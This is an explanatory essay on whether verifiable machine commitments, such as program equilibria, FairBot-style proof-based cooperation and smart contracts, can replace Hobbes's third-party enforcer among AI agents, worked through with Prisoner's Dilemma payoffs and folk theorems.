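# Verifiable Commitments Between Machines as a Substitute for a Third-Party Enforcer

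## Hobbes's argument and the work an enforcer does

A verifiable commitment between machines is a promise from one computer program to another that the recipient can check before relying on it. The program making the promise might open its code to inspection, supply a mathematical proof about its behaviour, or lock up money that it forfeits under fixed rules if it breaks the promise. Interest in such commitments has grown because AI agents now buy services, exchange information and delegate work on behalf of people, often dealing with agents owned by strangers. Promises between people usually rely on a third-party enforcer, a body outside the contract that can detect breach and compel performance or punish, such as a court backed by police.

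In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that promises between people who can harm each other are worthless without a power able to punish whoever breaks them: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Some present-day writers think technology has made his argument out of date. Michael Munger of Duke University, writing for Econlib, calls the state "obsolete" as a solution to Hobbes's problem and credits smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets and move them by fixed rules on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central authority). Munger declines to predict what form the replacement will take. Testing his claim requires looking at what Hobbes thought the problem was and then at what an enforcer does.

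### Why nobody wants to perform first

Hobbes starts from a rough equality of strength. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, "by secret machination or by confederacy with others", so strength alone keeps nobody safe. Two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies, and each knows that the other may attack. Hobbes calls this mutual distrust "diffidence". The reasonable response is "anticipation", which means overpowering others before they can attack. Even people who would rather live peacefully must do the same, because those who only defend themselves do not last long. Hobbes defines war as the whole period in which people know that others are willing to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if no fighting takes place.

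Chapter 14 places a contract in that condition. A covenant, in Hobbes's usage, is a contract in which at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it in the meantime. If a farmer hands over grain today in return for a neighbour's promise of timber in spring, he has only the neighbour's word until then, and Hobbes holds that "bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition, avarice, anger". Whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". Hobbes concludes that such a covenant is void "upon any reasonable suspicion" that the other side will not perform. The suspicion must rest on something that arose after the agreement, since a fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse them from performing.

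Under a common power with "right and force sufficient to compel performance", the farmer no longer has a reasonable fear and so no longer has an excuse. Hobbes says in Chapter 15 that the penalty must be "some punishment greater than the benefit they expect by the breach". In Chapter 17 he rejects two less demanding substitutes. A small alliance gives little security because a few extra people on the other side can defeat it, and a large crowd without a single direction starts to quarrel. His remedy is a sovereign, a power that no party can resist, which people set up by a covenant of everyone with everyone.

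Hobbes also considers an objection from the "Foole", who accepts that covenants exist and that people call breach unjust, but asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it benefits them. His best case is a breach so advantageous that the breaker can afterwards ignore "the power of other men", as when somebody seizes a kingdom.

Hobbes's argument for keeping covenants covers only cases where the other side has already performed or some power can compel performance. He judges an action by what a person could foresee, so a betrayal that succeeds by luck was still unreasonable. He also argues that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A person who openly thinks it reasonable to deceive allies can stay among them only if they make a mistake, which nobody can count on. Rebelling to gain a kingdom is also unreasonable, because the rebel cannot reasonably expect to win and, by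 winning, would teach others to rebel in turn.

Hobbes's reply works only if the allies find out about the breach and the breaker still needs them. In chapter 13, rough equality guarantees that need. But if a party becomes powerful enough to do without its allies, the reply gives it no reason to keep its word to them, and in that case the Foole seems to have the stronger argument.

### The same problem as a game

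Game theorists usually restate the farmer's difficulty as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the Rand Corporation, studied it in 1950 by having a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and neither sees the other's choice first. The running example here uses these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
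|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The standard letters for the payoffs are T = 5 for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 for the reward of joint cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of joint defection and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. By defecting, A gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. Defection is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 when both could have had 3.

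Joint defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. If both players cooperate, either can raise the payoff they receive from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can get 1 instead of 0 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0.

If both players promise beforehand to cooperate, the payoffs in the table stay the same. Each player still does better by defecting, either to avoid the 0 if the other breaks the promise or to collect 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps it. Taking turns does not help either, as David Hume saw in the eighteenth century when he described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who is helped first gets 5 by withholding help the next day and only 3 by returning it. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home, which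 brings 1 instead of the 0 from helping, so both lose their harvests.

An enforcer can change the payoffs by fining every defector an amount F. Defecting on a cooperator then yields 5 − F, which is worse than the 3 from cooperating if F exceeds 2. The same fine also makes cooperation the better reply to a defector. This follows Hobbes's rule that the punishment must be greater than the benefit expected from breaking the agreement. If the enforcer catches only one breach in four, the fine must exceed 8 to have the same average effect.

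Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes had this structure in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* gives two alternatives to the Prisoner's Dilemma reading. In one, people are too short-sighted to see their long-term interest, and in the other, pride and spite overrule their calmer judgement. The choice of reading matters for machines because a patient negotiator without pride might avoid both of these problems and need no sovereign. Those traits would not help it in the table above, where two players who reason perfectly still finish with 1 each.

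### What the enforcer does besides punishing

To impose the fine in the example, somebody must know what happened and decide that it counted as a defection. An enforcer has five jobs: recording the terms, detecting breaches, judging disputed cases, compelling performance or punishing breaches, and protecting people outside the contract.

If a company pays in March for machine parts that a supplier must ship in June, the terms need to be recorded in a form that an outsider can read. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, treat this as the main purpose of a written contract, because without one an authority willing to step in would not know what the parties had agreed. The company can easily tell if no parts arrive, but it is much harder to tell whether the supplier has kept a promise to keep the designs secret. The economist Thomas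 Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a bribed voter in a secret ballot. The buyer cannot see the vote, so he may have to make payment depend on the election result, which the voter barely influences.

The parts may also arrive but be of doubtful quality. Hobbes separates the question of fact (what happened) from the question of right (whether it broke the rule), and wants an arbitrator for both. He writes that nobody is fit to judge their own case, or a case in which they profit from one side's victory. Force comes in only after all this.

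In discussions of contract, the enforcer's most easily overlooked job is protecting people who are not parties to the agreement. Hobbes notes that a private person may forgive a debt but not a robbery, because robbery also injures the commonwealth. A sovereign protects outsiders partly by refusing to enforce certain promises. Schelling observes that competitors may be unable to reach a price agreement if the law will not uphold it, and their customers are better off as a result. A mechanism that carried out every agreement would also enforce the price agreement.

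Hobbes thought a single sovereign had to hold all these powers, since a ruling has no effect unless it can be enforced, and divided authorities may fight. Recent proposals for AI agents divide them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent deposit a financial stake before taking on a task. The client then has a fixed period to object by posting a matching sum. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the stake is released or confiscated. Errors discovered later lower the agent's reputation score.

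### Repeated play in place of punishment

Reputation can substitute for a court. Kate Sills's essay on smart contracts cites the economists Oliver Williamson and Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities often keep order and hold people to their promises without government. In theory, this works through repeated play, where the threat of losing future cooperation deters people from breaking promises, as a fine would.

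Suppose the two players meet again and again, and each gives the next round a weight δ between 0 and 1. The weight can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round at all. Both follow a strategy known as GRIM: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect forever. Cooperating throughout is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which sums to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if the former is at least as large as the latter, and rearranging gives

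δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. With δ = 0.3, the figures are about 4.3 and 5.4, so cooperation is no longer sustainable. Cooperation isn't guaranteed even above the threshold, because both players always defecting is also an equilibrium. Repeated play replaces only the enforcer's role in punishing defection. The players still have to see what each other did and agree on what counted as defection.

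Cooperation in a repeated game breaks down if the players know which round is last. Both defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to lose. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Human players mostly ignore this until the last few rounds of a long game. John Nash, commenting on Flood and Dresher's experiment, attributed this to people's inability to reason backwards through a hundred moves, a weakness that highly capable AI agents may not share. The argument assumes that each player is certain of the other's rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes results in which a little doubt about this restores cooperation.

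Hidden identity is probably the more practical problem for software. Sills describes "whitewashing", in which someone breaks a promise and returns under a new name. A player who could do this every round would collect 5 each time from partners who trust newcomers. Partners can distrust all newcomers, which penalises the honest ones, or require each name to belong to a real person or business, but then somebody has to vouch for the link. AI agents make the problem worse because, as Wyse and colleagues note, their operators can start and end them at will.

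A betrayal can also win a prize that ends the game, like the kingdom in the Foole's argument. At δ = 0.9, all future cooperation is worth 30, so a single betrayal that brings more than 30 and leaves the victim unable to retaliate is worth committing. Raising δ to 0.99 only raises that threshold to 300.

### Commitment, and a society of delegates

Schelling asked instead how a person can make a promise believable by changing their own situation, and described the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller can believe the buyer's refusal to pay more. The tactic can fail, because the seller might pay the third party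 to cancel the bet.

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe because breaking it has become impossible or unprofitable. It helps the person who makes it. A contractor with no assets to pay damages, for example, may not get a contract, which is why Schelling wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Schelling also found it remarkable that there was "no simple, universal way for persons or nations to assume commitments", and machine commitment is an attempt to supply one.

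This would matter most in a society where every person has a highly capable AI delegate, an agent that acts for one person or group and bargains with other such agents. Delegates would arrange purchases, leases and loans, and settle disputes. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers a starker version in which no AI system has a decisive advantage over the rest and no outside law binds them all. Even perfectly loyal delegates would face Hobbes's problem, because the payoffs in the table would be those of the people they serve, and a loyal delegate would defect for the same reason its owner would.

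*The Agent Economy* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can sue an AI agent, and presents the smart contract as a replacement that "serves simultaneously as the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system". The premise is right, but the people and companies behind an agent may still be liable for what it does. The case for machine commitment is stronger where the owner is anonymous, lives in another country or cannot repair the damage with money.

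Experiments with current AI agents suggest that binding agreements help them cooperate. Wyse and colleagues had language models play a board game in which each player may need the other's coloured chips to reach a goal. In one version, players promise to pay for each other's later moves and can break those promises, as in Hume's harvest example. The researchers then let the players negotiate contracts before the game began. Under one type of contract, the game software automatically transferred a chip when a player stepped on an agreed square, and gave a score of zero to any player who could not pay. Across six models, the contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. However, each model played only against a copy of itself. The game software and a separate judge model acted as the enforcer, so the experiment leaves open whether agents could enforce agreements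 themselves.

Machine commitment is supposed to change the timing of enforcement. A court acts after a breach, whereas a program can let the other side check performance in advance or make it automatic. Leskelä distinguishes a central system that punishes defectors from an arbitrator that only verifies whether a commitment is genuine, and expects agents to accept the arbitrator more readily. Programs that read each other's code before acting could verify commitments without any central system.

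*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that uses online tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract, and a program called the Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent with a budget of €2,000. Whatever its motives, the agent cannot overspend or send the passport to anyone but the consulate. A reserve of €300 goes to the agency once there is proof that the bookings are confirmed and the visa has been granted. The family no longer has to trust the agent, but it must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. Some terms, such as whether a hotel suits a family, cannot be written as a formula. For these, the two sides choose an AI model in advance and accept its verdict as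 true. People outside the contract get only the protection that the parties chose to write into it.

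## Programs that condition on each other's code

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma might cooperate if doing so made the other player cooperate too. In the ordinary game it doesn't, because neither player's choice affects the other's. But if both players submit programs to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before acting, player A's program can cooperate or defect depending on what player B submitted. This gives B a reason to submit a program that cooperates.

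### Choosing a program instead of an action

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other programs and then acts in an underlying game, called the base game. The players receive the base game's payoffs for those actions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the example of two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Both gain if both open it, but each would most like to keep their own space closed while the other opens theirs.

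Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a compact definition for two players. Take a set Σ of permitted programs, and write run(p, q) for the action that program p outputs after reading program q. If A submits p and B submits q, A's payoff is

U_A(p, q) = u_A(run(p, q), run(q, p)),

where u_A is A's payoff in the base game for A's action and B's action. B's payoff U_B has the same form. The pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if

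U_A(p\*, q\*) ≥ U_A(p, q\*) for every p in Σ, and U_B(p\*, q\*) ≥ U_B(p\*, q) for every q in Σ.

In a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other program stays the same. This differs from a Nash equilibrium in the choice of actions because if A submits a new program, B's unchanged program reads it and may act differently in response.

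Programs in this setting condition on each other's text rather than each other's actions, because comparing two texts always gives an answer, while promises about actions can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to do whatever the other does, joint cooperation and joint defection both fit their promises.

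### Cooperating only with a copy

Several people found the central example independently. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, was trying to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's argument that two fully rational players will make the same choice because they are alike, and so should both cooperate. Howard replaced the players with programs, since a program can check whether two programs are alike. He took the set-up from Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players who each have a number encoding their whole program written on their forehead. As the article went to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Ariel Rubinstein presented it again in a 1998 book and Tennenholtz in 2004, according to the history in Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Tennenholtz gave program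 equilibrium its name.

Howard called his program MIRROR, and later writers call it CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(other_program):
    if other_program is identical to this program:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The second line requires the program to have access to its own text. Tennenholtz's programming language includes a term, MY PROGRAM, that refers to that text. Without the term, such access looks impossible, because a full quotation of the program would have to include the quotation itself, and so on without end.

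Howard solves this by writing the program in two halves. The first half is a set of instructions, and the second half is a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. The quotation covers only the first half, so it never has to contain itself, but using it twice specifies the entire text. Howard's version in the programming language BASIC takes 37 lines. Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own text a quine.

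If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If B submits any other program, A's program finds a mismatch and defects, so B gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. B therefore gets at most 1 by deviating, compared with 3 by staying, so the pair is a program equilibrium. B cannot get the 5 for defecting on a cooperator, because A's program cooperates only with a text that would also cooperate with it.

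Nobody has to perform first or punish a breach afterwards. A's program already contains its response to a defecting program when B decides what to submit. Howard also showed that such programs do well among a mix of programs. In his imagined tournament, five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play the other nine once. With this report's payoffs, each MIRROR program would score 4 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 17 and each defector 9.

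### What the folk theorems prove

Tennenholtz extended the result from the Prisoner's Dilemma to any game with finitely many players and actions. Programs can sustain only outcomes that give each player at least its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the running example this is 1, because a player who defects never gets less than 1 and an opponent who defects can stop that player from getting more. Tennenholtz defines the level from the opponents' side, as the lowest payoff they can force on a player who responds as well as possible. With two players who may randomise, the two definitions give the same number.

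He proved that a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it in the base game, possibly by randomising independently, and it gives every player at least their security level. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that circulated before anyone published it. A program game needs only one round, whereas the repeated game in the previous section required the players to care enough about future payoffs (δ of at least 0.5).

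The proof generalises CliqueBot. Every player submits the same text, which lists what each player should do if everyone complies and how the others should act to hold any given player to the security level. Each program compares the other texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its part of the agreed outcome. If player i's text differs, it plays its part in punishing player i. A lone deviator therefore gets at most the security level, which is no better than the agreed payoff. Conversely, no two-player equilibrium can give a player less than the security level, because that player could switch to a program that ignores the other text and plays the strategy that guarantees that level.

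In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player punishes by defecting, which they would do anyway. In other games, punishing can hurt the punisher, so a human might call it off. The program carries out the punishment regardless, which makes the threat believable.

Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger theorem for two-player games. Their model covers "commitment devices" of any kind, including programs, contracts and lawyers known to be tough or flexible, and it lets the players coordinate their randomness. They show why coordination is needed with a game in which each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, both get 0. A shared coin toss that decides who fights would give each player 5 on average. Players who randomise separately sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish, so the best equal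 result they can reach is an average of 3.125 each, when both fight with probability 5/8.

In the proof, the shared coin is built from the players' own submissions. Each player names a lottery over outcomes, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, the mechanism adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. A result below one half might mean that A fights and B relinquishes, and a higher result might mean the reverse. Neither player can tilt the lottery, because the result is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as one of the two numbers is. If the players name different lotteries, their fallback actions are played. Each player has drawn this action at random, with probabilities that hold the other to the security level.

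The two numbers must stay secret until both players have submitted them, which seems to require a third party to hold them. For a simple coin toss, Kalai and colleagues suggest a cryptographic substitute. Each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and later reveals the factors. Under their theorem, each player can also decline to commit and simply play the base game, and the other player's device cannot react to the action chosen.

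The extra power matters when two delegates compete for one indivisible thing, but it adds little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where separate randomising already reaches the best combinations of payoffs.

### Too many equilibria

The theorems offer less of a replacement for Hobbes's sovereign than they seem to, because the outcomes that programs can sustain include the bad ones. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the base game in which players do not randomise remains an equilibrium of the program game. If B submits a program that always defects, A can get no more than 1, so always defecting is a best reply and joint defection remains an equilibrium.

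If those were the only two programs, A should prefer CliqueBot, which gets 3 against a copy of itself and 1 against a constant defector, while constant defection gets 1 against both. But A may also face texts that divide the gains differently. Suppose the common text makes A always cooperate and B cooperate with probability 0.4. On average, A then gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and B gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. A gets at most 1 by deviating, so it does best to accept. The theorem covers splits down to 1 for A and about 4.33 for B, and it does not imply that each player will get 3. A player able to publish first could use such a text to extort the other.

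Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem, comparing the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a possibly infinite stack of contracts, where no sale takes place unless both sign the same one. They think the two are fairly likely to do so if they can talk beforehand. That is plausible for two people who mainly want a sale, but less so for delegates whose owners would gain a great deal from a different contract. Kalai and colleagues also raise the possibility of offering only fair contracts, which would help, and ask whether an outside entity would have to draw up the selection.

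The theorems also assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information by letting them reveal it conditionally, and gives conditions under which the outcome is still efficient.

Even players who agree to aim for a payoff of 3 each can miss it if the text of their programs differs. Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to one line creates a program that recognises its own copies and defects against the original. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that the same happens if the programs differ by a single comment, or if one is in C++ and the other in Python. Both players then get 1, although each program would have cooperated with a copy of itself. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutines that the programs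 use for the game in question. Programs that differ elsewhere could then cooperate, but those subroutines would still have to match exactly.

A program that understood the other's code could ignore a changed comment. Other researchers have designed programs that prove or simulate what the opponent will do, and language models can now read code directly. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but an error rate near one in eight, even with such a predictable partner, would make code reading an unreliable basis for a commitment.

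### The enforcer hidden in the assumptions

The programs appear to manage without a third party because the model assumes that the code each side reads is the code that runs. This assumption removes the need for two of the enforcer's five jobs from the previous section, recording the terms and detecting breaches. If B could show CliqueBot but run a program that always defects, B would get 5 and A would get 0. Tennenholtz's model prevents this by having one shared computer hold, compare and run both files. Two delegates running on their owners' separate servers don't share a computer that can do this.

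The model also requires every program to finish and name a definite action. Howard noticed that two programs that simulate each other would run forever, so he imposed a time limit. Tennenholtz permits only programs without loops, and assumes that an invalid program does not run and that its author gets a payoff worse than any in the game. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and later restrict the permitted programs so that nobody can stall on purpose. A judge has to apply the time limit or declare a program invalid. Kalai and colleagues make this explicit in their example of the shops, where the newspaper "or some other legal entity" checks that the advertisements lead to definite prices.

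Compelling performance is the enforcer's largest job, and the model replaces it with the assumption that players cannot act outside their programs. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs is not necessarily the authority that carries out the actions they select. For disk space this matters little, since software can open the space itself. But if a farmer's program outputs "cooperate", the farmer can still keep the timber in the barn. Nothing in the program game stops the farmer from stealing the neighbour's grain that night, either.

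The last assumption is that everyone affected is a player, so there are no outsiders to protect. In real markets, sellers' commitments can harm customers, who have no program in the game. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that when shops promise to match any competitor's price, charging the monopoly price can become the best policy for every shop, whatever the others do. Two sellers could also use CliqueBot to uphold a price agreement that a court would refuse to enforce.

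## Cooperation between programs that are not identical

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. To cooperate more widely, a program can search for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do, or it can run the other program's code. Both methods can lead to cooperation, even though they seem to create an endless loop because the other program's action depends on what it determines about the first.

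### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program named FairBot:

```
FairBot(other_program):
    if there is a proof that other_program cooperates with FairBot:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express claims about programs because a number can encode any program's text. FairBot cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, because a proof of this is easy to find, and defects against one that always defects, because no proof of cooperation exists.

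Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is much harder to see. Each program seems to be waiting for the other to commit first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about a hundred graduate students and faculty, and around 95% predicted defection.

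The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "a proof of φ exists" and PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem is then:

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that a statement φ would be true if it had a proof in PA, then PA can prove φ. PA cannot prove in general that its own proofs guarantee truth, even though proofs are supposed to do so. Otherwise, it could prove that 0 would equal 1 if "0 = 1" had a proof. By the theorem, it would then also prove that 0 equals 1.

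For two FairBots, the condition holds because of the way they are written. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The derivation has four steps:

1. If B has a proof, FairBot 1 finds it and cooperates, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
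3. Together these give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and each player gets 3. PA can carry out the first three steps itself, because they use only the two programs' code and basic facts about proofs.

The loop disappears because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. This sentence, Ψ, is "if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate". If Ψ has a proof, there is also a proof that Ψ has a proof, and combining the two gives a proof that both programs cooperate. FairBots that find such a proof cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is Ψ itself. This argument is therefore a proof of Ψ, and so both programs cooperate.

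FairBot is also safe from exploitation if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and soundness guarantees that the opponent does. FairBot therefore never gets the payoff of 0, and its opponent never gets 5. Two FairBots form a program equilibrium because a player who switches to another program gets at most 3. With an unsound system, FairBot might "prove" that a defector will cooperate, and so be exploited.

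FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a flaw and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, while FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both.

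The second test needs a stronger proof system. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would contain a proof of everything, so this requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore uses PA plus that assumption. As a delegate, it would negotiate well for its owner but take advantage of anyone whose delegate was naively generous.

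### Search budgets and what happens by default

FairBot as described may have to search forever for a proof. Critch's version checks only proofs of up to k symbols and defects if it finds none. Later work calls this program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough. The two programs can have different length limits and different code. Critch's theorem covers any two programs that each cooperate if there is a short enough proof that the other cooperates, where the length allowed grows with the length of the other's code.

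If k is too small, both programs defect even though a slightly longer search would have found the proof. The theorem guarantees that a large enough k exists but does not give its value.

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses the default. It defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so with a sound proof system it never defects against a cooperator. Although it appears to be the more generous of the two designs, two CupodBots with large proof-search budgets defect against each other. Löb's theorem applies to defection as well as cooperation, so each finds a proof that the other will defect.

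Nobody had established what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot until Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for their own proof system in November 2026. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever budget they share. With the payoffs of the running example and large budgets, the results are as follows, with the row player's payoff first:

| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
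| CupodBot | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

In the programs' proof system, "cooperate" and "defect" are symbols that stand for 0 and 1, and the axioms don't specify which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the symbols turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it cooperates. Both searches must therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates by default.

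Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome but could not prove it, because an ordinary proof system need not treat the two actions symmetrically. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of their approximately 159,000 lines of code.

A designer should always choose DupocBot over CupodBot, because it earns more against either opponent. The programs differ only in which action they look for and which they fall back on, but the consequences are hard to see from the code, and even specialists misjudge them. Critch and colleagues presented a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. But Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, the program defects against every opponent.

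Limited budgets cause a further difficulty when a program cooperates only because its own search has failed. To predict that cooperation, DupocBot has to prove that a search of k symbols finds nothing, and the proof may itself need more than k symbols. How many it needs is an open problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that the opponent is CupodBot. This program cooperates with DupocBot, but whether DupocBot cooperates in return depends on the open problem. The same problem determines whether two copies of PrudentBot get 3 each or 1 each when both of its tests share a single budget.

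Some evidence suggests that proof-based programs would spread if people tried out many designs. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations made up of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and DefectBot, in which the more successful programs became more common. Every randomly chosen starting mix ended in full cooperation under one answer to the open problem, and 95.9% did under the other. This bears on the problem of too many equilibria, because the populations did not settle on mutual defection, even though it remained an equilibrium. However, eight hand-picked programs are a small sample of what competing companies might write.

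### Running the other program

A more direct approach is to run the opponent's program, see what it does and copy it. As Howard noticed, two programs that did this to each other would run forever. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small amount of unconditional cooperation:

```
GroundedFairBot(other_program):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
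        run other_program against GroundedFairBot
        and copy its action
```

Suppose ε = 0.05 and both players submit this program. A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of cooperating without running anything, so the chain ends after 1/0.05 = 20 runs on average. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies the move of the one below. Both players therefore get 3 every time. About one chain in 170 takes more than a hundred runs.

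Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each simulated run acts as an imaginary earlier round, so a single real round can have some of the deterrent effect of repeated play.

Unlike FairBot, GroundedFairBot can lose to a defector. Against DefectBot, it cooperates 5% of the time and otherwise copies the defection. DefectBot earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, and GroundedFairBot earns 0.95. An opponent would still do worse by switching to DefectBot, since cooperating earns 3.

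A subtler deviator might cooperate most of the time and defect occasionally. Suppose it cooperates with probability p. It cannot tell whether it is being simulated, so it uses the same p in the simulation and in the real game. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the deviator earns on average

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + 1(1 − p)(1 − q).

As p approaches 1, the slope of this expression approaches 1 − 3ε. If ε is above one third, the slope is negative and a player gains by defecting occasionally. If ε is one third or less, full cooperation is the best reply. Checking only constant defectors would miss this. At ε = 0.4, DefectBot earns 2.6, which suggests that cooperation is safe, but a program that cooperates 80% of the time earns 3.016. The limit depends on the payoffs, and ε can be as high as two thirds in Oesterheld's 2022 note on compatibility, which uses a game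 where the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5.

### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two others to run. Cooper and colleagues calculate that at ε = 0.05, if the program decided separately about each opponent, every run would start an average of 2 − 2ε = 1.9 new ones. Ten levels down there would be more than 600 runs on average, and the process might never end. The average number of new runs drops below one only if ε exceeds one half, and a program that cooperates that often regardless of what others do gives them little reason to cooperate.

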